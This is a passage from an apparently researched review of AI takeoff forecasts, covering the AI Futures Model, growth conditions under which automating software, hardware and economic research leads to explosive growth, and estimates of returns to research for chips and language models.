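He also questioned the model's tendency to produce fast takeoffs when the Automated Coder arrives early. If it arrives late, companies will have accumulated far more chips by then, and takeoff could be extremely fast. In the model, though, new chips contribute less to a late takeoff, because compute grows more slowly after 2030.

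Subtracting one median date from another doesn't give these durations. At the time of the interview, Lifland's median dates for the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was 1.25 years. A small chance of very long delays pushes the later median date back without changing the median gap much.

### How the AI 2027 forecast differed

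In the *AI 2027* scenario, superintelligence arrives about a year after automated coding. The takeoff forecast published with the scenario used a simpler calculation than the new model and started from a "superhuman coder", a stronger AI than the Automated Coder. A company would do as well with this AI as with 30 times as many coders, each as good as the company's best and working 30 times as fast.

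For each step between milestones, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how long the existing human researchers would need without AI's help, then divided that time by the uplift AI would provide. In an example Lifland gave AXRP from memory, a step that would take people three years takes about seven months if AI makes research five times as fast. In the full calculation, uplift rose gradually during each step.

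They based the uplift figures partly on surveys about, for example, how much better the best researchers' taste is than the median researcher's. The estimates of human-only time were rougher, and Lifland considers them the method's biggest weakness.

| | AI 2027 takeoff forecast | AI Futures Model, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute during takeoff | Fixed | Grows along a preset path |
| Source of the pace | Human-only time divided by uplift | Equations for coding, experiments and taste |
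| Length of each uplift doubling compared with the last, median | About 0.7 times | About 1.2 times, from taste alone |

The new model has a slower median takeoff, but it still gives a 38% chance of going from superhuman coder to superintelligence at least as fast as the old median. AI Futures Project attributes most of the slowdown to a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. They based this estimate on how quickly AI had passed through the range of human ability on other measures. Adding compute growth sped up the slowest cases, since new chips can restart progress that would otherwise have faded.

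AI Futures Project also changed its forecast of when takeoff would begin. With Lifland's median inputs, the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from reducing the modeled speedup that AI gives research before it can do all the coding. In the old arrival model, an AI that made research twice as fast also made software efficiency grow twice as fast indefinitely, even though the remaining improvements get harder to find. The old takeoff forecast did not have this error, because it compared people and AI working on the same step.

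### What changed in 2026

The two updates in 2026 mostly changed the expected start of takeoff. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New AI models had continued the fast trend in METR's time horizons. Lifland and Kokotajlo now thought the horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months, down from five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

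Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the gap between the two milestones hardly changed. The only revision to takeoff was a small change to Kokotajlo's inputs, which made takeoff slightly faster.

In August, AI Futures Project added two other ways to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift. A simplified version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made coding twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028.

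All three methods gave similar dates, and the overall forecasts moved only slightly earlier. The agreement made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for each method, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views.

The August update also made two changes that affect takeoff speed in opposite directions. One was to simulate the time needed to train a new AI before software improvements take effect, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

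Lifland raised his input for how quickly AI's taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, and his estimate of the best researchers' taste from 3.7 to 4 times the median, both based on a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. If his other inputs stayed as they were in December, each doubling of uplift would take about 7% longer than the last, instead of 20% longer. Kokotajlo's values of 3 and 4 would make each doubling about 10% shorter than the last. A modest disagreement about how fast taste improves can therefore determine whether taste alone produces an explosion.

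Brendan Halstead, a co-author who first published his own forecast in August, expects that including automated hardware research would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely. Instead of modeling this research, he gave each simulation a maximum takeoff length of two, five or ten years, or no limit, with equal probability. He also gave a quarter of the simulations a minimum of six months, to allow for delays nobody had thought to model. Both limits apply to the time from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

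The project clarified in August that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible and don't account for governments deliberately slowing it down.

### Criticism of time horizons and taste

Thomas Kwa's main criticism in his METR note is about the shape of the time-horizon trend. Changing how much easier or harder each doubling becomes can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and he thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to determine which shape is right. His own model doesn't use time horizons but still predicts 99% automation of AI research in late 2032, even though AI in his model never automates the research completely.

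Lifland defends faster-than-exponential growth by arguing that long tasks share many skills. An AI that can do a 100-year task needs few new skills for a 500-year task, whereas going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks may require many. Kokotajlo adds that an exponential trend would never produce an AI that beats people at tasks of every length, and he expects such an AI eventually. This supports faster-than-exponential growth at some point, but it doesn't show when it should start.

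Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past data equally well and get 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland replied that forecasts will have to rely on such intuitions until researchers find a trend that more people agree on. He also said that critics, including Peter Johnson and the blogger titotal, had found real problems in the original arrival forecast, which the modellers corrected. He rejected titotal's broader argument that this kind of forecasting has little value.

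Uplift is a better basis for the forecast because it is clearer what level of uplift corresponds to an Automated Coder, but uplift is hard to measure. The estimates that AI Futures Project considers range from 1.04 times, the low end of a METR study, to 4 times, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, the simple calculation gives dates from autumn 2027 to spring 2030, which is still a wide range but much narrower than 2028 to 2049.

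These objections affect when takeoff starts much more than how long it lasts. After the Automated Coder arrives, time horizons no longer directly influence the results, and taste becomes the most important input. Kwa doesn't model taste as a separate skill because he sees its early form as continuous with the planning that coding requires. He accepts that takeoff could be faster than his model predicts if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient.

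The evidence on taste is limited. The model assumes that each step above the median researcher multiplies taste by the same factor, up to a limit. An AI three times as far above the median as the best human in a thousand would then get about 50 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. The modellers checked this pattern with a survey that had only 12 responses and covered only human researchers. Taste may depend on experience of running experiments, in which case a shortage of compute would slow its improvement too.

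Lifland told AXRP there was essentially no public research on how quickly AI's taste improves as it becomes more capable. P-Zero Research has begun to test this, and Halstead reports preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans. But the tasks have answers researchers can verify, and choosing a research direction that may take years to produce results could be much harder.

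## How hardware and economic feedback add to the software loop

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines software, hardware and economic feedback in one growth model. The paper gives a condition under which growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising. The condition applies to both software-only and integrated models, so it can show how much hardware and spending would help a software loop that is too weak to produce explosive growth by itself.

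### From one technology to several

The simplest case is software research on a fixed number of chips. AI does a share f_S of the research tasks and people do the rest. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, a 10% increase in AI labour raises total research effort by about f_S × 10%. In the standard research equation with λ = 1, each 1% of extra effort eventually makes software about 1/β_S % better. Better software then increases AI labour by the same percentage, because the chips can run more copies of the AI.

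One trip around the loop therefore multiplies a small gain by f_S/β_S. If this factor is above 1, each round of improvement leads to a larger one. With full automation, the factor is 1/β_S, which equals the returns to software research, r, when λ = 1.

Two technologies can sustain each other's progress even if neither improves itself. Suppose better software only helps chip research, and better chips only help software research. If 10% better software leads to 5% better chips, and every 1% improvement in chips leads to 3% better software, then the original 10% gain in software leads to a further 15% gain. The strong effect of chips on software makes up for the weak effect of software on chips, but there would be no loop if either effect were missing.

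With more technologies, there are many such routes, and some overlap. Davidson and colleagues record the strength of every link in a matrix, a grid with one row and one column for each technology. The matrix's *dominant eigenvalue* is the factor by which a gain is multiplied at each step once it has spread through the whole network. In the two-technology example, a full circuit takes two steps, so the eigenvalue is the square root of 1.5, or about 1.22. Growth is explosive if the eigenvalue is above 1. If it is below 1, each round of improvement is smaller than the last, and growth settles at a rate that depends on inputs from outside the loops, such as the number of human researchers.

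The last step is to add economic output. Higher output pays for more chips, which increases AI labour even if neither software nor chip designs improve. General research, such as on manufacturing methods, raises output further.

### The condition for explosive growth

The amount of AI labour depends on software efficiency, chip performance per dollar and the money spent on chips. Because every loop works by increasing this one quantity, the eigenvalue condition reduces to a sum:

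f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)β_A) > 1

Each *f* is the share of tasks that AI performs in one sector. Y stands for the production of goods and services, S for software research, H for hardware research and A for general research. Labour's share of output is 1 − α.

Each term is the extra AI labour that a 1% increase in AI labour would eventually produce through that sector. In the first term, AI labour raises output, and spending on chips rises with it. The last term is divided by labour's share because higher productivity also leads to more investment in machines and buildings, which raise output again.

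A software-only model sets every term except f_S/β_S to zero. The Full Takeoff Model includes the first three terms but takes general productivity as given, so it has no equivalent of the fourth.

From earlier studies of how quickly ideas get harder to find, Davidson and colleagues take β_S = 1, β_H = 0.2 and β_A = 3.1. With a labour share of about 0.6, the thresholds are:

| Sectors in which AI does a share f of the tasks | Sum | Share needed to reach the threshold |
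|---|---|---|
| Software research | f | 100% |
| Hardware research | 5f | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 6f | About 17% |
| All four sectors | 7.54f | About 13% |

Software research alone reaches the threshold only at full automation and never passes it. Software would improve at a constant percentage rate at that point. Hardware research needs much less automation to reach the threshold because, in past data, each doubling of research effort has come with about five doublings of chip performance.

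The 13% figure depends mainly on this estimate for hardware. If β_H were 0.4, the threshold for all four sectors would be about 20%. If AI automated no hardware research, it would have to do about 39% of the tasks in the other three sectors.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about their results, that automating a hardware research task contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in producing final goods. The values above give a ratio of five for this comparison. The ratio between hardware research and general research is about nine, so the column may have compared the wrong pair.

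The condition uses percentages within each sector, regardless of the sector's size. Chip research employs far fewer people than the production of goods and services, so 20% of its tasks is much less work than 20% of production tasks. AI could therefore pass the threshold while most people's jobs had hardly changed.

The threshold is also low because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. If AI does 13% of the tasks in a sector, every doubling of AI labour raises the sector's output by about 9%, however much AI labour there already is. The gains would shrink if human tasks became a bottleneck, although Davidson and colleagues find that growth could still be explosive if AI took over new tasks fast enough.

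Automation has its largest effects close to the threshold. If the sum is 0.5, an improvement leads to another half as large, then one a quarter as large, and so on, so the total effect is twice the original improvement. If the sum is 0.9, the total is ten times the original. In the column, the authors calculate that automating 8% of tasks would be enough to double the economy's long-run growth.

### Full software automation and a six-year singularity

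Davidson and colleagues also consider a case in which AI does all software research but only 5% of the tasks in each other sector. The terms are then:

| Sector | Automation | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | 100% | 1.00 |
| Hardware research | 5% | 0.25 |
| Goods and services | 5% | 0.05 |
| General research | 5% | 0.03 |
| Total | – | 1.33 |

The other sectors add only a third as much feedback as software, but that is enough to move growth from steady to explosive. They would also make up for a weaker software loop, because their contribution of 0.33 lowers the threshold that r for software must exceed from 1 to about 0.67. Under Davidson and Houlden's range of estimates for r, the lower threshold would raise the probability of acceleration from 58% to roughly 75%.

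In the simulation of this case, growth reaches a *singularity* within six years, meaning that the equations give infinite output. Davidson and colleagues calibrated the simulation to trends in AI progress. In their column, they report that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and that the compute needed to train AI to a given level has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. They call the calibration illustrative and "back-of-the-envelope", and it leaves out bottlenecks between tasks. No real economy could reach infinite output, so the six years measure how quickly growth would accelerate until some limit outside the model stopped it.

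Software progress accelerates in this case because it depends on a growing supply of compute. With λ and β_S both equal to 1, doubling compute doubles the speed of fully automated software research, so every added chip raises the growth rate of software. Compute that grows along a preset path, as in the AI Futures Model, also speeds up software progress. But in that model faster software progress can't produce more chips, so this part of the acceleration lasts only as long as the preset path keeps rising.

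The condition for explosive growth is a threshold and gives no date. How long an explosion takes also depends on how fast technology is improving at the start and how far the sum is above 1. For a single technology with λ = 1, growth reaches infinity after 1/(g(1 − β)) years, where g is the initial continuous growth rate:

| Sum (1/β) | Initial growth rate | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 50% a year | About 8 years |
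| 1.05 | 50% a year | About 42 years |
| 1.33 | 5% a year | About 80 years |

All three cases meet the condition, but only the first would count as a fast takeoff. Davidson and colleagues also warn that an explosion could take many decades if the feedback is only just strong enough. The 13% threshold therefore gives little information about how long a takeoff would last unless the modeller specifies the starting growth rate and the pace of further automation.

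### When better AI pays for more compute

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same eigenvalue method but give more detail on how income improves AI. Income can buy compute or data for training, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

sk/β + ym + sye/β > 1

The symbols other than β are elasticities:

- *s* is the effect of better software on AI capability.
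- *k* is the effect of AI capability on the pace of software research.
- *y* is the effect of AI capability on output.
- *m* is the combined effect of more training compute and more data on AI capability.
- *e* is the combined effect of more compute for experiments and for AI researchers on the pace of software research.

The first term is the software loop, the second is the gain from spending extra income on training compute and data, and the third is the gain from spending it on research compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that these stocks of compute and data eventually grow in proportion to output.

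If AI capability has no effect on output, *y* is zero and the last two terms disappear. That leaves sk/β > 1, the condition for acceleration through software alone. Davidson and Houlden's model is the case in which *s* is 1 and *k* is the effect of extra AI labour on research.

AI research could accelerate while *y* stays small. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help produce goods and services. AI might become very good at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as making code faster, without becoming much more useful in most businesses. Software progress could then accelerate without adding much to the income available for chips.

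Output in this model can mean a country's GDP or the revenue of a single AI company. In the second case, the company reinvests its earnings in chips or data, and its purchases are too small to change prices much. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this reinvestment loop is already happening. The loop can speed up AI progress even if its effect on GDP is small. In a survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, while AI companies' revenues were roughly tripling every year.

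Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated the full condition, but some of their estimates for the software loop give an idea of what it would take. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The software loop would sustain acceleration by itself if each extra point on the index made AI research about 15% more productive. They calculate a gain of about 9% per point from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with AI, and they think this is probably too high. At 9%, the software loop would have about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain acceleration by itself.

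Spending on training compute could supply the rest. In their data, doubling training compute raises the index by about 4.5 points. At that rate, the second term would make up the missing 40% if each extra point raised the company's revenue by about 6%. A company whose revenue tripled while its models gained 16 points would have increased its revenue by about 7% per point.

This rough calculation probably overstates the economic loop, because revenue also grows when a company finds new customers or already has more chips to serve them. Investors also finance much of AI companies' spending, so budgets depend on their expectations as well as on current sales. The calculation still shows that acceleration is possible at a company that reinvests its income, even if the software loop is below the threshold.

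The single-company interpretation is also less reliable when the whole industry expands at once. One company can buy more chips near the current price, but if all its competitors do the same, chip makers have to build factories and prices may rise. GATE represents this with steeply rising costs for rapid expansion.

### How likely each loop is to accelerate by itself

Forethought's research note *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) estimates whether progress would accelerate after AI had fully automated each loop. In the note, the combined loops accelerate if their r values sum to more than 1, which is the same idea as the multi-sector condition with full automation. The note relies on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden that had not yet been published.

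| Loop | Probability that it accelerates by itself | Probability together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 50% | About 50% |
| Chip quality | About 65% | About 75% |
| Chip quantity | About 80% | About 90% |

For software, Forethought puts r at around 1 or slightly higher. For chip quality, it starts from the estimate of about five doublings in performance for each doubling of all research inputs. It assumes that researchers' thinking accounts for 60% of those inputs, which lowers r to about 3. It then roughly doubles r because better chips let developers train more capable AI as well as run more copies. Finally, it reduces r to about 4 because ideas should become harder to find.

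An r of 4 is far above the threshold, and the past data would support a probability much higher than 65%. Forethought chose the lower figure partly because some experts think today's chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. The estimate therefore depends mostly on whether decades of rapid progress can continue.

The argument for chip quantity relies less on past data. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots and chips, twice as many robots can build twice as much. This puts the loop at the threshold, and any improvement in robot technology pushes it above that. Scarce raw materials could weaken the loop, but Forethought points out that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity.

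The combined probabilities imply that the loops would often fail for the same reason. If software and chip quality were independent, at least one would be strong enough about 82% of the time, and two weak loops might also succeed together. Forethought's figure is lower, at 75%, because the loops are correlated. For example, if greater intelligence doesn't help much with research, all three loops become weaker. Forethought calls the estimates very rough. They also leave out regulation and other human obstacles, so the overall probabilities of acceleration are lower.

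Chip production is the feedback loop most likely to accelerate, but also the slowest to start. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson and colleagues use the growth of Nvidia's revenue to estimate that it would take about 12 months to make as many AI chips as already exist. They also estimate that making more chips could raise effective compute by 5 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth, and by another 9 if industry could use all the energy the sun emits.

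They describe three ways in which the loops could follow one another:

- *Gradual.* Software and chip quality are not enough for acceleration. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024, then accelerates as AI and robots expand chip production, until effective compute doubles in months or less.
- *Bumpy.* Software improves rapidly by about 3 OOMs and then slows down. Hardware and industrial growth start slowly afterwards but eventually become very fast.
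- *Rapid.* Software improves by at least 6 OOMs within months. The resulting AI shortens delays in chip research and production, so those loops take over before progress visibly slows.

A software-only model can represent the beginning of the second and third scenarios, but in the first it would show AI progress fading with no later acceleration. In the first two scenarios, the length of takeoff could also vary greatly depending on the end point. In the bumpy scenario, AI might fully automate AI research quickly but still need years of chip production to reach superintelligence.

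### Broad automation or automated research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of AI's effect on growth will come from automating ordinary work. They estimate that private research added about 0.2 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1988 and 2022, and that public research added roughly as much again. Output per unit of labour grew by about 1.9% a year, so formal research accounts for only about a fifth of this. About half came from giving workers more equipment and other capital.

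Erdil and Barnett then compare the effects of automating research with those of automating labour in general. A 1% increase in labour across the American economy raises output by about 0.6%, which they estimate is around five times the effect of a 1% increase in research. Businesses also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They conclude that AI companies will earn more by automating ordinary jobs, and that a much larger economy could then invest more and learn from experience. They think this "general automation explosion", as they call it, could eventually raise economic growth to ten times today's rate or more.

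The multi-sector condition partly supports Erdil and Barnett's argument. They assume for the sake of argument that research causes all productivity growth, and estimate that a 1% increase in general research raises productivity by about 0.3%. Davidson and colleagues' β_A of 3.1 implies almost the same number. Under the multi-sector condition, automating a given share of production therefore contributes nearly twice as much as automating the same share of general research. Broad automation could even meet the condition without AI doing any software or hardware research, but AI would have to perform about 65% of the tasks in production and general research.

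The disagreement is mainly about AI research. In Davidson and colleagues' condition, software research counts as much as production, and hardware research counts five times as much. A field can have little effect on today's economy and still determine how quickly AI improves. We can't settle this with past growth accounts, because they measure what research contributed when people did the work and better technology didn't produce more researchers.

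Erdil and Barnett consider a software-only explosion unlikely because they expect a shortage of experimental compute to stop it. They point out that experimental compute and software efficiency in AI have both grown about three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that software progress depends on experimental compute. They acknowledge that there is no good estimate of how easily AI labour could replace experiments. If they are right, chip production would determine the speed of takeoff, and chip makers would need AI throughout their supply chains to increase production faster. Davidson and colleagues' simulation leaves out this kind of bottleneck, so its six-year result is not evidence against the objection.

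Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to automate many ordinary jobs before it can do all the work of a researcher. They list 14 tasks that medical scientists perform and judge that only six require abstract reasoning alone. The others involve things like handling samples, operating equipment or directing long studies.

This is good evidence that biology and medicine will need more than a clever chatbot, but weaker evidence that AI research will. Software researchers work on computers, and AI companies can collect data on their own staff's work. Chip research is a harder case because much of the knowledge passes from one specialist to another, and engineers have to test their ideas in physical experiments.

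Evidence from 2026 is consistent with AI speeding up software work before the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, while most executives in the survey had seen no effect of AI on their firms. Merged code is a poor measure of research progress, and AI researchers do much more than write code. Ordinary work could still become more automated than AI research if the remaining research tasks, such as choosing which experiments to run, prove especially hard to automate.

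## How quickly research gets harder: the estimates

These acceleration thresholds all depend on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times a technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Nobody can yet observe r when AI does all the research, but Eth and Davidson point out that forecasters can estimate it from what human researchers have achieved. This assumes that AI researchers would use up the easy ideas at the same rate as people do.

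### Dividing efficiency growth by effort growth

The usual method needs only two growth rates. If software improves at a steady percentage rate, growing effort and harder ideas must cancel out in the standard research equation, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of software. Rearranging gives

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

where g_A is the growth rate of software efficiency and g_R is the growth rate of research effort. Both are continuous rates, which means the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

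In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a rate of 0.99 a year, which can serve as g_A for language models. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, a rate of 0.86 a year. Dividing 0.99 by 0.86 gives an r of about 1.15, so software progress would accelerate slightly.

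Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists several other measures of effort. Each gives a different r for the same software progress:

| Measure of research effort | Yearly growth | r |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector | 1.23-fold | 4.8 |
| Software researchers, inferred from the 2026 multi-sector model | 2.1-fold | 1.3 |
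| Staff at leading AI companies | 2.4-fold | 1.15 |
| Staff and experimental compute, weighted by cost | 3.2-fold | 0.86 |
| Spending on compute alone | 3.7-fold | 0.76 |

The right measure of research effort depends on where the improvements came from. If researchers throughout the sector contributed, hiring at the leading companies overstates how fast effort grew. If most progress came from experiments on ever more chips, counting only staff credits them with gains that the chips made possible. Total staff is also a poor measure of the number of researchers, because companies hire for sales and other work too.

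Spending has to be corrected for price changes before it can serve as a combined measure of people and chips. If a company's research budget triples in a year while the average price of what it buys falls by 20%, it buys 3.75 times as many research inputs, and r is 0.75 instead of 0.90. Cunningham and colleagues note that no standard price index fits AI research, since the price of computing falls quickly while wages don't.

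Another problem is that the efficiency data mostly come from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and the staff data from after it. The formula is also exact only when progress is steady. If companies have recently started hiring faster, software progress will take time to catch up, and the ratio will understate r in the meantime.

### Chips and the whole economy

The most commonly used estimates for other technologies come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists. Takeoff modellers take from it a β of 0.2 for computer chips and 3.1 for productivity across the economy. With λ = 1, these correspond to returns of 5 and about 0.32.

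At these values, doubling chip performance requires increasing cumulative research by about 15%, while doubling the productivity of the whole economy requires increasing it to almost nine times its current total. Software with an r of 1 lies between them, since each doubling requires doubling cumulative research.

Ideas for improving chips have also become harder to find. If chip performance doubles every two years and β is 0.2, research effort has to grow by about 7% a year to keep up that pace. Effort therefore doubles every ten years, while performance rises 32-fold in the same time.

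### Chess programs, computer vision and language models

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated in *Estimating idea production* (2024) that r is 0.83 for computer chess. At that value, a chess program that did its own research would improve more and more slowly. Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated r for computer vision and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The table gives Tadepalli's own estimates and the published ones as he reports them.

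| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Chess strength is easy to measure, but a chess program has little in common with the AI that might automate research. Language models are much closer to that kind of AI, and Ho and Whitfill's whole range of estimates for them is above 1. That range probably understates the uncertainty, because changing only the measure of effort can move the estimate across the threshold.

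Eth and Davidson collected evidence on how fast efficiency has improved in different fields. In image recognition, the compute needed to train a system to a fixed standard halved every 9 months in one analysis and every 16 in another. It halved every 4 to 6 months for translation, every 4 months for the board game Go and every 25 days for the video game Dota, though these figures cover short periods. Outside AI, close to half of all types of algorithm barely improved over several decades. Eth and Davidson gave the most weight to language models and estimated that efficiency doubles about every six months.

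### How fast language models improve

Estimates of yearly efficiency gains for language models mostly run from about 3-fold to 10-fold, and part of the spread comes from what they include:

| Yearly gain | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|
| About 3-fold | Compute for pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text |
| 3.2-fold | Compute for running a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions |
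| 3.5-fold | All software improvements, including those made after pretraining |
| 10-fold | All software improvements, in a 2026 estimate by Ho |

The figure for running a model comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who studied the falling prices of models that anyone can download and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. Without this correction, the price of a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score.

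Estimates for pretraining leave out later training, better prompts and the tools that developers build around a model. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which, in particular areas, a single improvement of this kind often helped as much as multiplying training compute by five, and occasionally by 100. A broader estimate should therefore be higher, but also less certain. The 3.5-fold figure, from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, has a 95% interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold.

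Because r depends on the logarithm of progress, large differences in progress produce smaller differences in r. If research effort triples each year, 3-fold progress gives an r of 1 and 10-fold progress gives an r of 2.1. That difference is still enough to turn a borderline case into a strong acceleration.

Training efficiency can also improve at a different rate from running efficiency, which determines how much AI labour a given amount of compute provides. If a model half the size can reach the same performance, running it takes half the compute, but training it takes only about a quarter, because smaller models also need less training data. For improvements of this kind, an r based on training efficiency would be twice as high as one based on running efficiency. Eth and Davidson expect the two efficiencies to improve at similar rates overall, because other techniques reduce only the compute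 needed to run a model.

### The values that modellers chose

The table converts the main models' assumptions to r. For GATE, it uses a β of about 0.3, which follows from how quickly software progress slows at constant spending before GATE's ceiling on software has much effect.

| Model | Technology | r | What counts as research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Software | 1.25 | Spending |
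| Full Takeoff Model | Hardware | About 5 | Spending |
| GATE | Software | About 0.5 | Spending |
| Davidson and Houlden | Software | 1.2 (range 0.4–3.6) | AI labour, with experimental compute fixed |
| Multi-sector model | Software | 1 | Research labour |
| Multi-sector model | Hardware | 5 | Research labour |
| Multi-sector model | General research | 0.32 | Research labour |

The software values other than GATE's are almost the same, although they measure different things. Davidson and Houlden start from a higher figure than others because they count gains in capability as well as efficiency, then reduce it because experimental compute is fixed. It is therefore partly a coincidence that their result is close to Tadepalli's 1.07, which includes neither adjustment.

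GATE's lower value comes from its pessimistic λ. The lower value matters less than it would in a software-only model, because AI researchers in GATE don't improve along with the software.

### Can more copies replace a better researcher?

Using a single r means treating all improvements in AI as equivalent to extra copies of the same researcher. Tadepalli objects that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model separates progress in *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in *efficiency*, how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

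Tadepalli holds compute and the number of human researchers fixed. People do the tasks that AI can't, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. If only efficiency improves, AI becomes extremely productive at the tasks it can do, but the tasks people do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks, and the total supply of AI labour doesn't grow. An explosion needs both kinds of progress to be fast enough, and the slower one determines the long-run pace.

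Each therefore has its own returns, and both must exceed 1:

r_E = g_E / g_R

r_C = k s g_h / ((1 − σ) g_R)

The first formula is the usual ratio, with g_E as the growth rate of efficiency on tasks that AI can already do. The second estimates how quickly tasks that only people can do are disappearing. Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which grows at rate g_h. He counts only the share *s* of this growth that comes from better software, because training compute is fixed in the scenario. The number *k* measures how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer, which determines how much work each increase in the horizon automates.

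With his central values, the calculation goes as follows:

1. METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a rate of 1.93 a year. Software accounts for 46% of this, or 0.89.
2. With *k* at 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still have to do. The human-only share therefore shrinks at about 1.16 a year.
3. The required rate is (1 − σ) g_R. With σ at 0.61, the value in GATE, and g_R at 0.86, this is about 0.34.
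4. Dividing 1.16 by 0.34 gives capability returns of about 3.45.

The required rate is low because removing human bottlenecks has a large effect. At this σ, unlimited AI labour could achieve about six times as much if the human-only share were halved.

For efficiency, Tadepalli averages four estimates. He gives half the weight to the falling cost of running language models (1.17 a year) and splits the rest equally among three estimates from training (0.99, 0.92 and 0.09). The weighted average is 0.92, and dividing it by 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

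| Result | Efficiency | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate of returns | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| 95% interval | 0.45–2.52 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Share of simulations above 1 | 56% | 85% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations. Only efficiency is too slow in another 37%, only capability is too slow in 7%, and both are too slow in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli says the 49% isn't the probability of a software intelligence explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence.

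Uncertainty about efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the variation in whether an explosion occurs. Learning the values of all the other inputs together would remove only 24% of that variation. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. In the central case, cutting the efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough to prevent an explosion.

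The central estimate of 1.07 is an average of figures that vary widely. The lowest, 0.09, counts only improvements that help equally at every scale of training. Leaving it out would raise the efficiency returns to about 1.26, while including experimental compute in research effort would lower them to 0.80. I therefore put little weight on whether the central estimate is above or below 1.

The finding that capability is progressing fast enough looks stronger, but Tadepalli fitted *k* to only 15 tasks, all of which took people more than four hours. Fitting it to tasks longer than one hour would give 0.52 and lower the capability returns to about 1.4. None of the measured tasks took longer than 18.5 hours, so they are weak evidence about research projects that last for months. The tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which many research problems lack.

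Tadepalli's model has no experimental compute, and it assumes people always keep some share of the research tasks. It treats even an AI with much better research taste than any person as only more efficient. Falling costs on old tests wouldn't reflect better taste, so the model can't rule out an explosion driven by better taste, which the AI Futures Model allows. If AI automated all research tasks, the capability condition would no longer matter and only efficiency would.

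### Measuring the loop with a capability index

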